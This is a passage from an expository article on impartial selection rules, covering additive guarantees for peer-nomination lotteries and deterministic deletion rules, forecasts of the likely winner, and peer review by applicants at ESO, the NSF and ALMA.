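An additive guarantee implies a ratio that improves as the favourite's score rises. If a rule's average shortfall is never more than 200 votes, it achieves at least 80 percent of the highest score when the favourite has 1,000 votes, and 98 percent when she has 10,000. An additive guarantee that grows more slowly than the group therefore gives a ratio close to 1 in a large group when a fixed share of members vote for the favourite. It also covers unpopular favourites, because it requires no minimum score.

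Caragiannis and colleagues calculate an additive guarantee for the slicing mechanism. If the favourite has too few votes for the proof to apply, the shortfall is at most her score, which is below roughly $1/\varepsilon^8$. Otherwise, it is at most roughly $\varepsilon n$. Setting $\varepsilon = n^{-1/9}$ makes the two bounds equal, so the shortfall grows no faster than $n^{8/9}$, which is only slightly slower than $n$. They also found simpler lotteries with much better guarantees.

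### A sample that draws up a shortlist

For single nominations, their lottery uses a random sample to draw up a shortlist. In a group of 5,000, it could work as follows:

1. Draw 50 names at random, putting each name back after drawing it. The people drawn form the sample and cannot win.
2. Put everyone outside the sample who has a vote from inside it on the shortlist.
3. Count the votes of everyone who is not on the shortlist. The shortlisted member with the most of these votes wins.

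If the people in the sample name only one another, the shortlist is empty and nobody wins.

A member can't use her vote to get onto the shortlist, because only members outside the sample can win, and their votes don't affect who is shortlisted. Once she is on the shortlist, her vote doesn't count.

The more supporters the favourite has, the more likely she is to be shortlisted. If 1,000 people name her, the sample will almost certainly include one of them. If only ten do, it probably won't, but missing her loses the group at most ten votes. When she is on the shortlist, the count leaves out at most 50 votes, because 50 people can nominate at most 50 others, so the winner is at most 50 votes behind her.

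A larger sample is more likely to include one of the favourite's supporters, but it also makes the shortlist longer and is more likely to include the favourite herself. With $k$ draws, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the average shortfall is at most

$$2(k-1)+\frac{n+1}{k+1}.$$

The best choice of $k$ is about $\sqrt{n/2}$, so the shortfall grows with the square root of *n*. For 5,000 members, the shortfall is at most about 196 votes.

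They also show that no lottery of this general type can guarantee an average shortfall of smaller order than $\sqrt{n}$ votes. They consider rules that choose the winner from the people named by a sample, where the members of the sample cannot change who is in it by changing their votes. The sample must then be independent of all the votes. If some member has at least a $1/\sqrt{n}$ chance of being in it, suppose everybody else names her. She is ineligible whenever she is in the sample, so the winner falls short of her by about $\sqrt{n}$ votes on average. If no member has that high a chance, suppose the favourite has $\sqrt{n}/2$ supporters and nobody else has more than one. At least half the time, none of her supporters is in the sample, so she can't win.

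Without randomness, these rules are almost useless. The sample must always consist of the same people, and if one of them gets the votes of all *n* − 1 others, the winner can have only one vote.

### When members may name several people

The shortlist doesn't work as well if members may name any number of others, because a few people could put almost the whole group on it. Caragiannis and colleagues instead have officials draw $k$ names at random, again putting each one back, and count only the votes of the people drawn. If officials draw the same voter twice, her votes count twice. The person outside the sample with the most votes wins.

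The sample has to be much larger here because its votes are the only evidence of who is ahead. If the favourite leads a rival by $g$ votes in the whole group, her expected lead in the sample is about $gk/n$. Random variation in that lead is about $\sqrt{k}$, so only leads larger than about $n/\sqrt{k}$ can be detected reliably. But a larger sample is also more likely to contain the favourite, and the average loss from this is up to about $k$ votes. The two losses balance when $k$ is about $n^{2/3}$. A further factor of $(\log n)^{1/3}$ allows for the number of rivals who might lead in the sample by chance.

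The following table shows the average shortfall that the proofs allow for each lottery:

| Members | One nomination each | Any number of nominations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | No useful limit |
| 5,000 | 196 | 1,897 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,824 | 76,181 |

In a group of 100, nobody can receive more than 99 votes. The limit for unrestricted ballots is higher than that, so it guarantees nothing. In a group of 5,000, the permutation mechanism probably has the better guarantee. In the worst case it loses about a quarter of a popular favourite's votes, or roughly 1,250 if everyone names her. The sample's proven limit is smaller than the permutation mechanism's only in groups of more than about 20,000.

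### Deleting votes one at a time

Cembrano and colleagues, in their paper on iterated deletion, show that a rule without chance can match the square-root guarantee for single nominations.

A natural first option is a fixed quota of just over half the votes. In a group of 5,000, a member who misses this quota has at most 2,500 votes, so the shortfall is at most 2,500. A lower quota would reduce the maximum shortfall, but several members could reach it, and each might use her vote against the others.

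Officials could try to prevent this by deleting the votes cast by everyone who reaches the quota. But a member could then gain by changing who reaches it. Suppose the quota is 100. Ana has 400 votes, including one from Ben, and Dan has 399 and would win a tie. Ben has exactly 100 votes, including one from Ana. Because he reaches the quota, officials delete his vote for Ana, so she ties with Dan and loses. If she votes for somebody obscure instead, Ben has only 99 votes, his vote for her counts, and she wins.

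Cembrano and colleagues delete the votes in order and use two thresholds. For 5,000 members, the lower threshold can be 100 votes and the upper one 150:

1. Find the member with the most votes, and delete the vote she cast. This lowers the score of the person she named.
2. Among members whose own votes still count, find the one with the most remaining votes, and delete the vote she cast.
3. Repeat step 2 until everyone whose vote still counts has fewer than 100 votes.
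4. Give the prize to the member with the most remaining votes if she has at least 150. If nobody does, there is no winner.

A fixed order settles any ties.

In the example, officials now delete Ana's vote first because she has the most votes. That leaves Ben with 99 votes whether or not she named him, so officials keep his vote for her. Ana can no longer gain by naming somebody else.

The gap between the thresholds is needed because Ana's vote may change the order in which officials reach the most popular members. If they reach Ben before Ana, they also delete his vote earlier, which can lower another member's score and change who comes next. Each change is small, and at most 50 members can have 100 votes or more. A gap of 50 votes is wide enough for the changed order to match the original again before anyone near the lower threshold is affected. Officials therefore end up deleting the same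 people's votes however a winner votes, and she still wins.

### The price of choosing nobody

The same limit of 50 members also gives the guarantee, because the favourite loses at most 50 votes when officials delete votes. If somebody wins, she has at least as many remaining votes as the favourite, so she started with at most 50 fewer votes than the favourite. If nobody wins, the favourite has at most 149 remaining votes, so she started with at most 199.

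The worst case is therefore the one in which the rule selects nobody. An additive guarantee treats this as a winner with no votes, so the shortfall is the favourite's whole score. A lower threshold of $t$ allows at most $n/t$ members to reach it. If the gap between the thresholds is also $n/t$, the largest possible shortfall is about

$$t+\frac{2n}{t}.$$

This is smallest when $t=\sqrt{2n}$, which gives the guarantee of $\sqrt{8n}$ that Cembrano and colleagues prove. For 5,000 members, that is 200 votes. This limit holds every time, whereas the shortlist lottery has almost the same limit but only on average.

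The right to select nobody is convenient here but not essential. The group can name a default winner in advance, ignore her vote, and give her the prize whenever nobody reaches the upper threshold. She can also win by having the most remaining votes. Using a default winner adds at most one vote to the shortfall. But in a group of 5,000, a default winner with no votes could beat someone with nearly 200, so leaving the prize unawarded may be easier to defend.

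The rule is of little use to small groups. For the six colleagues, $\sqrt{8n}$ is almost seven votes, but nobody can receive more than five. For a group of 100, it is about 28, compared with 50 for a fixed quota.

Members may also cast more than one vote each. In the 2024 journal version, Cembrano and colleagues state that if each member casts at most about $n^\kappa$ votes, where κ is between 0 and 1, the shortfall grows no faster than $n^{(1+\kappa)/2}$. Any fixed limit on the number of votes, such as ten, corresponds to κ = 0, so the bound still grows as $\sqrt{n}$. If members may name up to about $\sqrt{n}$ others, κ is 1/2 and the bound rises to $n^{3/4}$.

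Better deterministic rules may exist. For single nominations, Cembrano and colleagues prove only that no deterministic rule can keep the shortfall below three votes in groups of every size. For a group of 5,000 with no outside information about the likely winner, the smallest shortfall a deterministic rule can guarantee could be anywhere from a few votes to 200.

### Why unlimited ballots defeat every rule without chance

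If members may name everyone else, κ is 1 and the guarantee grows as fast as the group. A rule that never selects anybody does as well, since its shortfall can't exceed *n* − 1. Caragiannis and colleagues had ruled out only guarantees of two votes or fewer, and only for rules that always pick a winner. Cembrano and colleagues show that *n* − 1 is the best possible guarantee, because every impartial rule sometimes fails to select a member whom all the others name and instead selects nobody or someone with no votes.

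A counting argument proves this. Suppose some rule picks a winner with at least one vote whenever a member has everyone else's vote. For each possible ranking of the group, with ties allowed, let each member vote for everyone else ranked above or level with her. Anyone at the top then has everyone else's vote, so the rule must pick a winner with at least one vote.

If the winner is level with other people, let her withdraw her votes for them. The ballots then match a ranking in which she stands alone just above them. If she stands alone with somebody below her, let her add votes for everyone on the next level down. The ballots then match a ranking in which she joins that level. In both cases only her ballot has changed, so she still wins. Applying the procedure again restores the original ranking.

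This pairs the rankings. The pairing would fail only if the winner were alone at the bottom, but then she would have no votes. So the number of rankings must be even.

But the number of possible rankings is odd; for six colleagues, for example, it is 4,683. Reversing a ranking gives a different ranking unless everyone is tied, so all but one of the rankings form pairs. The contradiction means no such rule exists.

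Banning abstentions hardly helps. Cembrano and colleagues show that if everyone must name at least one person but may name more, the best possible guarantee is still *n* − 2. A large group that wants a useful guarantee must either limit the number of names on each ballot or draw lots.

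## Using outside information about the likely winner

If members may name as many people as they like, every impartial rule that doesn't use chance does almost as badly as possible on some vote. An organiser who knows something about the likely result can still do well on average, because those votes may be very unlikely. This information can be a set of odds or the name of a likely winner.

### When the organiser knows the odds

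*Impartial selection with prior information* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2021) treats the ballots as random draws from probabilities that the organiser knows. In the opinion poll model, the organiser knows how likely each voter is to cast each possible ballot. In the popularity model, the organiser knows a single probability for each candidate, and every voter names that candidate with that probability, independently of all other votes. The uniform model is the special case in which all candidates are equally popular.

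All three models assume that voters decide independently. The guarantees limit the average shortfall over these random ballots, so they are weaker than guarantees that hold for every possible set of ballots.

One option is to ignore the ballots and give the prize to the member with the highest expected score. This is plainly impartial. With $n+1$ members, Caragiannis and colleagues show that the average shortfall is at most

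$$3+\sqrt{n\ln n},$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each score is a sum of many independent votes, so most of the random variation cancels out. The chance that a given member scores $\sqrt{n \ln n}$ votes more than expected is at most $2/n^2$, which makes it unlikely that anyone in the group does. For 5,000 members, the limit is about 209 votes. Without any information, a rule that doesn't use chance can fall short by 4,999.

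### Saving the information for close votes

The organiser can do better by counting the ballots and using the odds only if there is no clear winner. Approval voting with default extends Holzman and Moulin's plurality with default to ballots with any number of names. The organiser picks the member with the highest expected score as the default. The default wins unless somebody beats everyone else in pairwise comparisons, which leave out the votes of the default and of both people in the pair.

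The rule is impartial for the same reason as plurality with default. The winner always has at least as many votes as the default, so the rule is never worse than ignoring the ballots and choosing the default.

In the popularity model, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the average shortfall grows no faster than $(\ln n)^2$. The default candidate may score far below the favourite, but the default wins only if the highest scores are nearly equal. Such near-ties are rare in a large group because the scores are spread over a wide range.

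For example, take 5,000 members who each name every other member with probability 1/2. By a rough calculation, the favourite has about 130 more votes than the default on average, but the default wins only when the leaders are close, which happens about one time in twenty, so the average shortfall is around seven votes. The theorem gives no useful bound for a group of this size, because the bound in its proof is 100 million times $(\ln n)^2$. Caragiannis and colleagues also show that the shortfall can grow as fast as $\ln n$, whichever default the organiser picks.

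Knowing the odds doesn't improve the best possible ratio. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only members, and each independently names the other with probability 1 percent. The highest score is then 0.0199 on average. Under an impartial rule, Ana's chance of winning when Ben names her is the same whether or not she names him, and likewise for Ben. These two chances can't add up to more than 1, because both might name each other and only one can win. The winner's expected score is therefore at most 0.01, about half the average highest score.

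### When the odds are wrong

Caragiannis and colleagues assume that the odds are reliable, but say organisers should not expect this in practice. An organiser who ignores the ballots will select her expected favourite even if that person gets no votes. Caragiannis (2021) notes in *Impartial Selection, Additive Approximation Guarantees, and Priors* that rough estimates are enough for the square-root guarantee. Whether they are enough for the $(\ln n)^2$ guarantee is an open question.

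Approval voting with default is less vulnerable to inaccurate odds. Anyone who leads by at least three votes wins regardless of who the default is, because each comparison leaves out at most two of her votes. In a closer vote, a poorly chosen default can win with no votes at all, even if Ana and Ben tie with 90 votes each in a group of 100.

The rule can also do badly when the odds are accurate. Suppose every candidate has a twin, and each voter names both twins or neither. Nobody can beat her own twin, so the default always wins, and the rule does no better than one that ignores the ballots. The opinion poll model allows such ballots, so the $(\ln n)^2$ guarantee does not extend to that model. Caragiannis and colleagues call the example fragile because it exploits a specific feature of this rule, and they hope another deterministic rule can do better.

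The assumption that voters decide independently matters even more. If a piece of news leads everyone to name both Ana and Ben half the time, and both Cleo and Dan the other half, the two favourites always tie and the default wins. She has no votes at least half the time, so the average shortfall is at least about half the size of the group.

### A forecast that may be wrong

Cembrano and colleagues, in their paper on predictions, require only a forecast of who will have the most votes, and they limit the damage if it is wrong. They describe a rule with two numbers:

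- **Consistency** is the fraction of the highest score that the rule guarantees when the forecast is right.
- **Robustness** is the fraction that it guarantees whether the forecast is right or wrong.

Their motive includes AI systems that vote on one another, for which a language model outside the vote could supply the forecast.

For a single prize, always choosing the forecast winner has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 0. The ordinary permutation mechanism takes members in random order and counts only the votes of those who can no longer win. It does not use the forecast, so it guarantees 1/2 on both measures.

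Cembrano and colleagues use the forecast to change the order in which the permutation mechanism considers members. The forecast winner arrives at time ρ, which the organiser sets between 1/2 and 1 depending on how much they trust the forecast. Everyone else gets a random arrival time between 0 and 1, and the mechanism then runs as usual. When the forecast winner arrives later, more of her supporters come before her, so more of her votes count. The rule is still impartial because the order doesn't depend on the ballots.

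The winner always has at least as many votes as anyone receives from earlier members. If the forecast is right, each of the favourite's Δ supporters comes before her with probability ρ, so the winner's expected score is at least ρΔ. If the forecast is wrong, the forecast winner may have voted for the real favourite but comes before her only with probability 1 − ρ. Each of her other supporters comes before her with probability 1/2, so the winner's expected score is at least (1 − ρ)Δ.

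With ρ = 0.9, the consistency is 90 percent and the robustness is 10 percent. The robustness is this low only because the forecast winner may be the sole supporter of the most popular member. If the most popular member has ten supporters, at least nine of them have random arrival times, and the guarantee is (9 × 0.5 + 0.1)/10, or 46 percent.

A slightly wrong forecast is still useful. If the forecast winner has 90 votes and the favourite has 100, the same rule guarantees an expected score of at least 81.

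No impartial rule can have a consistency and robustness that add up to more than 1 in the many-nominations model. To see why, suppose the forecast is Ben, and consider three votes in which everyone except Ana and Ben abstains:

| Vote | What the guarantees require |
|---|---|
| Only Ana votes, for Ben | Ben's chance is at least the consistency |
| Only Ben votes, for Ana | Ana's chance is at least the robustness |
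| Ana and Ben name each other | Both chances are the same as above |

The last row follows from impartiality, because Ben's chance of winning can't depend on his own ballot and Ana's can't depend on hers. Both chances now apply to the same vote, so they can't add up to more than 1.

### Why not toss a coin?

The group can get the same guarantees by flipping a biased coin. With probability 2ρ − 1, it gives the prize to the forecast winner, and otherwise it runs the ordinary permutation mechanism. For ρ = 0.9, it follows the forecast 80 percent of the time, so the consistency is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9 and the robustness is 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1.

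Cembrano and colleagues object that the coin is unfair to a unanimous favourite whom the forecast missed. Suppose the forecast for a group of 100 is Ben, but everyone except Ana names only her. With the coin, Ben wins at least 80 percent of the time and Ana only about 20 percent. If the group instead gives Ben a late place in the order, Ana loses only if she comes first, which happens about 1 percent of the time. Neither method satisfies positive unanimity, which requires Ana to win for certain. As the group grows, her risk of losing shrinks towards zero with the late place but stays close to 80 percent with the coin.

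### Forecasts with single nominations

If every member must name exactly one other, the organiser can put the forecast winner last in the order, at ρ = 1. All her votes then come from earlier members, so the consistency is 1. Cembrano and colleagues prove that the robustness is 1/2.

The worst case is a favourite with two votes, one of them from the forecast winner. That vote never counts because nobody comes after the forecast winner in the order, so the prize may go to someone with only one vote. The guarantee for a wrong forecast rises to 62.5 percent if the favourite has four votes and 70 percent if she has ten. Without a forecast, the permutation mechanism guarantees 70 and 72.7 percent in these cases, so putting the forecast winner last lowers the guarantee only slightly when the favourite has many votes.

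In the six colleagues' original vote, Ben has three votes, Ana two, Cleo one and the others none. The winner's expected score depends on the forecast as follows:

| Forecast winner | Always choose her or him | Put her or him last | Ignore the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Ana | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Eve | 0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

If the forecast is Ben and he comes last, he wins whatever the order of the others. If the forecast is Eve, she never wins, because the leader always has at least one vote by the time she arrives. Over the 120 possible orders of the other five, Ana wins 50 times, Ben 46 and Cleo 24. The bad forecast lowers the winner's vote count by only about 0.15 on average.

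However, Ana is certain to win if she is the forecast winner, and wins about a third of the time without a forecast, so she has a strong reason to influence the forecaster. Impartiality removes the incentive to misuse a ballot, but it doesn't prevent lobbying before the vote, so the organiser needs a forecast that the members can't affect.

For single nominations, Cembrano and colleagues show that consistency and robustness can add up to at most 3/2. A rule with a consistency of 1 can therefore have a robustness of at most 1/2, and putting the forecast winner last achieves this limit. An organiser who trusts the forecast less can draw lots between this order and a fully random one. Each percentage point of robustness gained this way lowers consistency by two points, until both reach 2/3.

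### Forecasts for several places

With up to two winners, a forecast can improve the result without weakening the worst-case guarantee, even if the rule uses no lottery. The two-directional rule guarantees at least half of the highest possible total whatever order it uses, so the organiser can put the two forecast winners at opposite ends. Each then comes last in either the forward or the backward run, where all her votes come from earlier members. The rule therefore achieves the highest possible total if the forecast is right, and still at least half of it if the forecast is wrong.

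Consistency and robustness can again add up to at most 3/2, so even a lottery can't raise robustness above 1/2 without giving up some consistency. A lottery that ignores the forecast can guarantee 2/3.

To fill $k$ places, a deterministic rule can select $k-2$ of the forecast winners outright and use the two-directional rule for the last two places. Its consistency is 1 and its robustness is $1/k$, which matches the best known guarantee for groups of any size without a forecast.

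Lotteries do much better when there are many places. Cembrano and colleagues adapt the lottery of Bjelde and colleagues, which divides the members into $k$ random groups and picks one winner from each. They put one forecast winner in each group, so that the forecast winners don't compete with one another, and assign everyone else at random. Each forecast winner arrives at time ρ within her group. The consistency and robustness are

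$$\frac{k-1+\rho}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k+1-2\rho}{k+1}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{k}\right].$$

The following table compares the two extreme settings of ρ with the original lottery:

| Places | Guarantee without a forecast | Consistency and robustness, ρ = 1/2 | Consistency and robustness, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 83% and 53% | 100% and 35% |
| 8 | 62% | 94% and 58% | 100% and 51% |
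| 20 | 63% | 98% and 61% | 100% and 58% |

An organiser who fully trusts the forecast gives up about five percentage points of protection against a bad forecast when there are 20 places, and 25 points when there are three. A better rule may exist for three places, since the known limits do not rule out a robustness of up to 2/3 with a consistency of 1.

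## Peer review by the applicants themselves

A research funder with hundreds of applicants can ask each of them to review a few of the other proposals, since nobody has time to read them all. This divides the work among the people who create it, but every reviewer competes with the people she reviews.

### Telescope time and a bonus for agreement

The astronomer Michael Merrifield once had three weeks to assess 113 applications for time on the telescopes of the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which would take a full working week at 20 minutes each. In *Telescope time without tears*, Merrifield and Saari (2009) proposed that the applicants assess one another's proposals instead. Each applicant receives $m$ of the other proposals and ranks them as she expects the whole community would, rather than by her own taste. Anyone who doesn't return a ranking loses her own application.

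The organiser turns each ranking into points using the Borda count. First place earns $m-1$ points, second place $m-2$, and last place none. The totals give a provisional list of all the applications.

Next, the organiser checks how well each reviewer predicted that list. Let $r_{ij}$ be the place that applicant $i$ gives proposal $j$, and $R_{ij}$ the place that $j$ takes among the same $m$ proposals in the provisional list. Her score as a reviewer is

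$$Q_i = 1-\frac{1}{\lfloor m^2/2\rfloor}\sum_j |r_{ij}-R_{ij}|,$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the exact reverse. A high score moves her own proposal up the final list, and a low score moves it down. For a list of 100, Merrifield and Saari suggest moves of up to ten places, which they consider within the margin of error of the ranking.

They wanted the bonus to make reviewers take care and to deter them from marking down competitors. Their simulation of 100 applicants assumed that reviewers could not tell apart proposals within ten places of each other but otherwise ranked them correctly. When each reviewer ranked eight proposals, the combined list was about as accurate as that limit allowed.

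In 2013, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had applicants to a programme on sensors review each other's proposals. Each applicant ranked seven proposals, and her own proposal received a small bonus if her ranking resembled the overall one (Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues, 2015, *Impartial Peer Review*). According to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020), the pilot covered 131 applications from volunteers, and the NSF published no report on it.

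### Why the bonus does not make the scheme impartial

Suppose the six colleagues apply for one grant. Each ranks three of the others, for 2, 1 and 0 points:

| Reviewer | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
| Ben | Cleo | Eve | Dan |
| Cleo | Finn | Dan | Eve |
| Dan | Eve | Ana | Finn |
| Eve | Ben | Ana | Finn |
| Finn | Ana | Ben | Cleo |

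Ben has five points, Ana four, Cleo and Eve three each, Finn two and Dan one. A reviewer can earn a bonus of up to half a point by agreeing with the other reviewers. Ana's ranking matches theirs perfectly, which raises her to 4.5 points, but Ben still wins.

If Ana reverses her ranking, she loses the whole bonus and finishes with four points. Ben drops to three, and Dan rises only to three. None of her rivals can pass 3.5 even with a full bonus, so Ana wins.

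A larger bonus could deter Ana, but it would make the grant depend more on guessing other people's opinions. Suppose she thinks Dan's proposal is the best of her three, but expects the others to prefer Ben's. She can improve her own position by putting Ben first. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2019) compares this to Keynes's beauty contest, in which people try to guess what others will choose. Merrifield and Saari ask for a prediction, so Ana would be following their instructions. But then the group never hears from a reviewer who has seen something the others missed. Merrifield and Saari acknowledge that their scheme might favour safe, mediocre proposals.

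The bonus also works only if there is a consensus for reviewers to predict. Under the assumptions of the 2009 simulation, two reviewers would put a random pair of proposals in the same order about 90 percent of the time. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, measured this agreement among applicants to ALMA, a large radio observatory in Chile, and found that it was only 56 or 57 percent. Random rankings would give 50 percent, so a bonus for agreement would largely reward luck at ALMA.

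### A lottery among those who could have won

Kurokawa and colleagues designed an impartial alternative called Credible Subset. It fills up to $k$ places as follows:

1. Assign each applicant $m$ proposals at random, so that every proposal has $m$ reviewers, and add up the scores they give.
2. Call an applicant credible if she is among the top $k$, or would be if she had given zero to everything she read.
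3. Count the credible applicants, $c$. With probability $c/(k+m)$, draw $k$ of them at random as the winners. Otherwise, select nobody.

An applicant can lower the scores of at most $m$ rivals, so nobody below place $k+m$ can be credible, and the probability in step 3 never exceeds 1.

Her own scores can't affect whether she is credible, because step 2 in effect replaces them with zeros. They can affect how many others are credible, but the chance of selecting nobody cancels this out. A credible applicant always wins with probability

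$$\frac{c}{k+m}\cdot\frac{k}{c}=\frac{k}{k+m}.$$

In the example, Ana and Ben are credible. Ana would lead by four points to three if she had given Ben nothing, and no one else could take first place this way. With one grant and three reviews each, the organiser holds the draw half the time, so Ana and Ben each have a 1/4 chance. If Ana reverses her ranking, she becomes the only credible applicant, but the organiser then holds the draw only a quarter of the time, so her chance is still 1/4. Her lie only raises the chance that nobody wins from 1/2 to 3/4.

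The rule guarantees at least $k/(k+m)$ of the expected score that the ordinary top $k$ would achieve with the same number of honest reviews. It does much better with many places:

| Places | Reviews per person | Guarantee | Highest chance of selecting nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 30 | 7 | 81% | 19% |
| 413 | 9 | 98% | 2% |

The last row resembles the 2013 IJCAI conference on artificial intelligence, which accepted 413 papers and gave each reviewer fewer than ten.

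A funder could hardly tell its applicants that a random draw had cancelled the whole round. Kurokawa and colleagues point out that the funder can instead select fewer people each time and keep each applicant's chance of selection the same. With 30 places, seven reviews per applicant and 30 credible applicants, it could fund 24 or 25 of them every time. Aziz and colleagues object that the rule stops being impartial if it must always select someone, but this is true only if it must also fill every place.

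Kurokawa and colleagues prove that no impartial rule can improve on this guarantee in general, because $k/(k+m)$ is the best possible ratio when $k=m^2$ and the number of applicants grows. The ratio is relative only to the ordinary top $k$, which can itself miss an excellent proposal if the one person who would have loved it never reads it.

### Groups that set one another's shares

The lottery that splits the places equally among random groups can give a strong group too few places and a weak one too many. Aziz and colleagues' Exact Dollar Partition lets the reviews decide how many places each group receives:

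1. Divide the $n$ applicants into groups of nearly equal size.
2. Give each applicant $m$ proposals from outside her group. Rescale her scores so that they add up to one point.
3. Add up the points that each group's members receive. Divide by $n$ and multiply by $k$ to get the group's share of the places.
4. Round the shares to whole numbers by lottery.
5. Fill each group's places with its highest-scoring members.

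In one of their examples, eight applicants in four groups of two compete for five places:

| Group | Points received | Share of the places | Chance of a second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.22 | 22.0% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.22 | 21.8% |
| 3 | 1.63 | 1.02 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 2.47 | 1.55 | 54.5% |

Each group gets one place, and a draw decides which group gets the fifth.

The rule is impartial because an applicant always gives exactly one point to people outside her group, so she can't change her group's total, its chance of an extra place or anybody's rank within it. She can only move places between the other groups.

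The rounding is harder when several places are left over. Suppose five groups have shares of 1.1, 2.1, 1.3, 1.7 and 1.8, which add up to eight. After each group receives the whole number in its share, two places remain. Separate draws for each group might hand out too many or too few, so Aziz and colleagues use one draw between complete allocations:

| Places for groups 1 to 5 | Groups that round up | Probability |
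|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | 10% |
| 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3 and 4 | 10% |
| 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 3 and 5 | 20% |
| 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 4 and 5 | 60% |

The method first rounds up the groups with the smallest fractions. Groups 1 and 2 use up their 10 percent in the first row. By the end of the second row, group 5 has been rounded down 20 percent of the time, the most its share of 1.8 allows, so it is rounded up in every later row. On average, each group receives exactly its share, and the total is always eight.

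A fixed formula can't replace the draw. Members of a group can move points between other groups, so an impartial formula must set a group's places from its own share alone. With five groups and five places, the formula must then round a share of 1.5 the same way for at least two groups. Suppose these two groups have shares of 1.5 each and the other three have shares of 1, 1 and 0. The formula selects six people if it rounds both up and four if it rounds both down.

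A funder also can't choose several winners by repeating an impartial lottery for one prize, because applicants may then be able to improve their own chances by changing their votes. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each split a point between the other two, and the organiser draws two winners with chances in proportion to their points. If all three split evenly, Cleo has a 67 percent chance of winning a place. If she gives her whole point to Ana, her chance rises to 73 percent. Ana is now more likely to win the first draw, and Cleo then competes only with Ben, who has half a point instead of one.

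### When the good proposals are in one group

Aziz and colleagues show the advantage of flexible shares with an example in which 18 applicants, divided into three groups of six, compete for six places. Everyone agrees that four of the best six applicants are in the first group and two are in the second. The first group gives all its points to the second, and the other two groups give all theirs to the first. The groups therefore get four, two and zero places, and Exact Dollar Partition selects the best six. If each group had a fixed two places, two of the best six would lose out to two members of the third group.

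Flexible shares can also let weak proposals win. If one outstanding proposal is in a group of very weak ones, it may attract so many points that the group earns several places.

Aziz and colleagues simulated rounds modelled on the NSF pilot to see how often such problems matter. In each round, 130 applicants competed for 15 to 35 places, and each ranked 5 to 15 proposals. On average, Exact Dollar Partition selected 0.5 to 5 percent more of the top proposals than the rule with fixed places, and its results varied less. With 30 places and four groups, it selected about one more good proposal per round, and up to three more in the worst rounds.

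Impartiality reduced accuracy by a similarly small amount. On average, Exact Dollar Partition selected about one more proposal from outside the top group than choosing the highest scores from honest reviews did. When Credible Subset selected any proposals, it was as accurate as choosing the highest scores, but it selected none too often to be practical. Having each person review more proposals made an empty result more likely.

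The simulated reviewers were all honest and made random errors around the same true ranking. The comparison therefore shows the drawback of impartiality but not its benefit. If real applicants mark down their rivals, as competitors in experiments have done, the highest scores will be less accurate than they were in the simulation.

### Judging each proposal separately

Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov developed PeerNomination and later extended it with Lev. It doesn't divide the applicants into groups, but it can't guarantee an exact number of winners. Suppose a funder wants the best fifth of the proposals, and each applicant reads five. She nominates the one she ranks highest, and a proposal wins if at least three of its five reviewers nominate it. When an applicant's quota of nominations isn't a whole number, she rounds it down, and a lottery decides whether she makes one more.

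Like a fixed quota in a papal election, the rule is impartial because an applicant can't change how many nominations she receives or needs.

The number of winners depends on how much the reviewers agree. With 130 proposals, the target is 26 winners. If reviewers ranked at random, only about eight proposals would win. Even with perfect agreement, only about 22 would win, because some strong proposals compete with even stronger ones for the same reviewers' nominations. The funder can raise the average number of winners by allowing more nominations, but it can't know the final number in advance.

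The extended version gives less weight to reviewers who seem unreliable compared with others who read the same proposals. This creates a new way to cheat, because an applicant might use her reviews to discredit someone who had reviewed her harshly. Lev, Lyon and Mattei (2024) explain in *Impartial Peer Selection* that the rule stays impartial only if the organiser assigns reviewers in a particular pattern.

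### Conferences and lost expertise

Olckers and Walsh point out that these models fit academic review only if each author submits one paper, writes it alone and also acts as a reviewer. At a real conference, Ana may have written one paper with Ben, and Ben another with Cleo. If Ben reviews one half of the papers, both of his own must be in the other half. Ana and Cleo must then review the same half as Ben, and any other papers they have written must go in the same half as his.

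Xu, Zhao, Shi and Shah's Divide-and-Rank (2019) keeps such chains of authors and papers together. It splits the conference into two halves that review each other, ranks each half separately, and merges the rankings by giving each half fixed positions in the final list. An author's reviews affect only the order of the other half's papers, so they can't move her own. Long chains can make an even split impossible. Lev and colleagues report that the method works if the network of conflicts is suitable, and that it performed well on data from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. But the fixed positions bring back the earlier difficulty if most of the good papers are in one half.

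Any division into groups also prevents some of the best-qualified people from reviewing a paper. A paper loses about half of its potential expert reviewers with two random groups, and about a quarter with four. If all the specialists in a small field are in one group, none of them can review the others' papers. Dhull and colleagues (2022) call this loss of expertise the price of strategyproofness and look for divisions that keep it low.

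Evidence from ALMA suggests that losing some experts may not harm the written feedback much. In 2025, 228 reviewers rated comments by other reviewers without knowing who had written them. Carpenter and Corvillón report that comments from people outside the field scored about as well as those from specialists. But a useful comment doesn't prove that its author ranked the proposals well.

### What observatories do now

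ALMA has used applicant review for most proposals since 2021, and for all but its largest programmes since 2022. Each research team names one member, who ranks ten proposals from other teams. If she doesn't, ALMA rejects her team's proposal. The change spread the work over many more people:

| | Expert panels, 2019 | Applicants, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,759 | 1,595 |
| Reviewers | 158 | 1,106 |
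| Reviews | 10,702 | 15,931 |
| Average reviews per reviewer | 68 | 14 |
| Average reviews per proposal | 6 | 10 |

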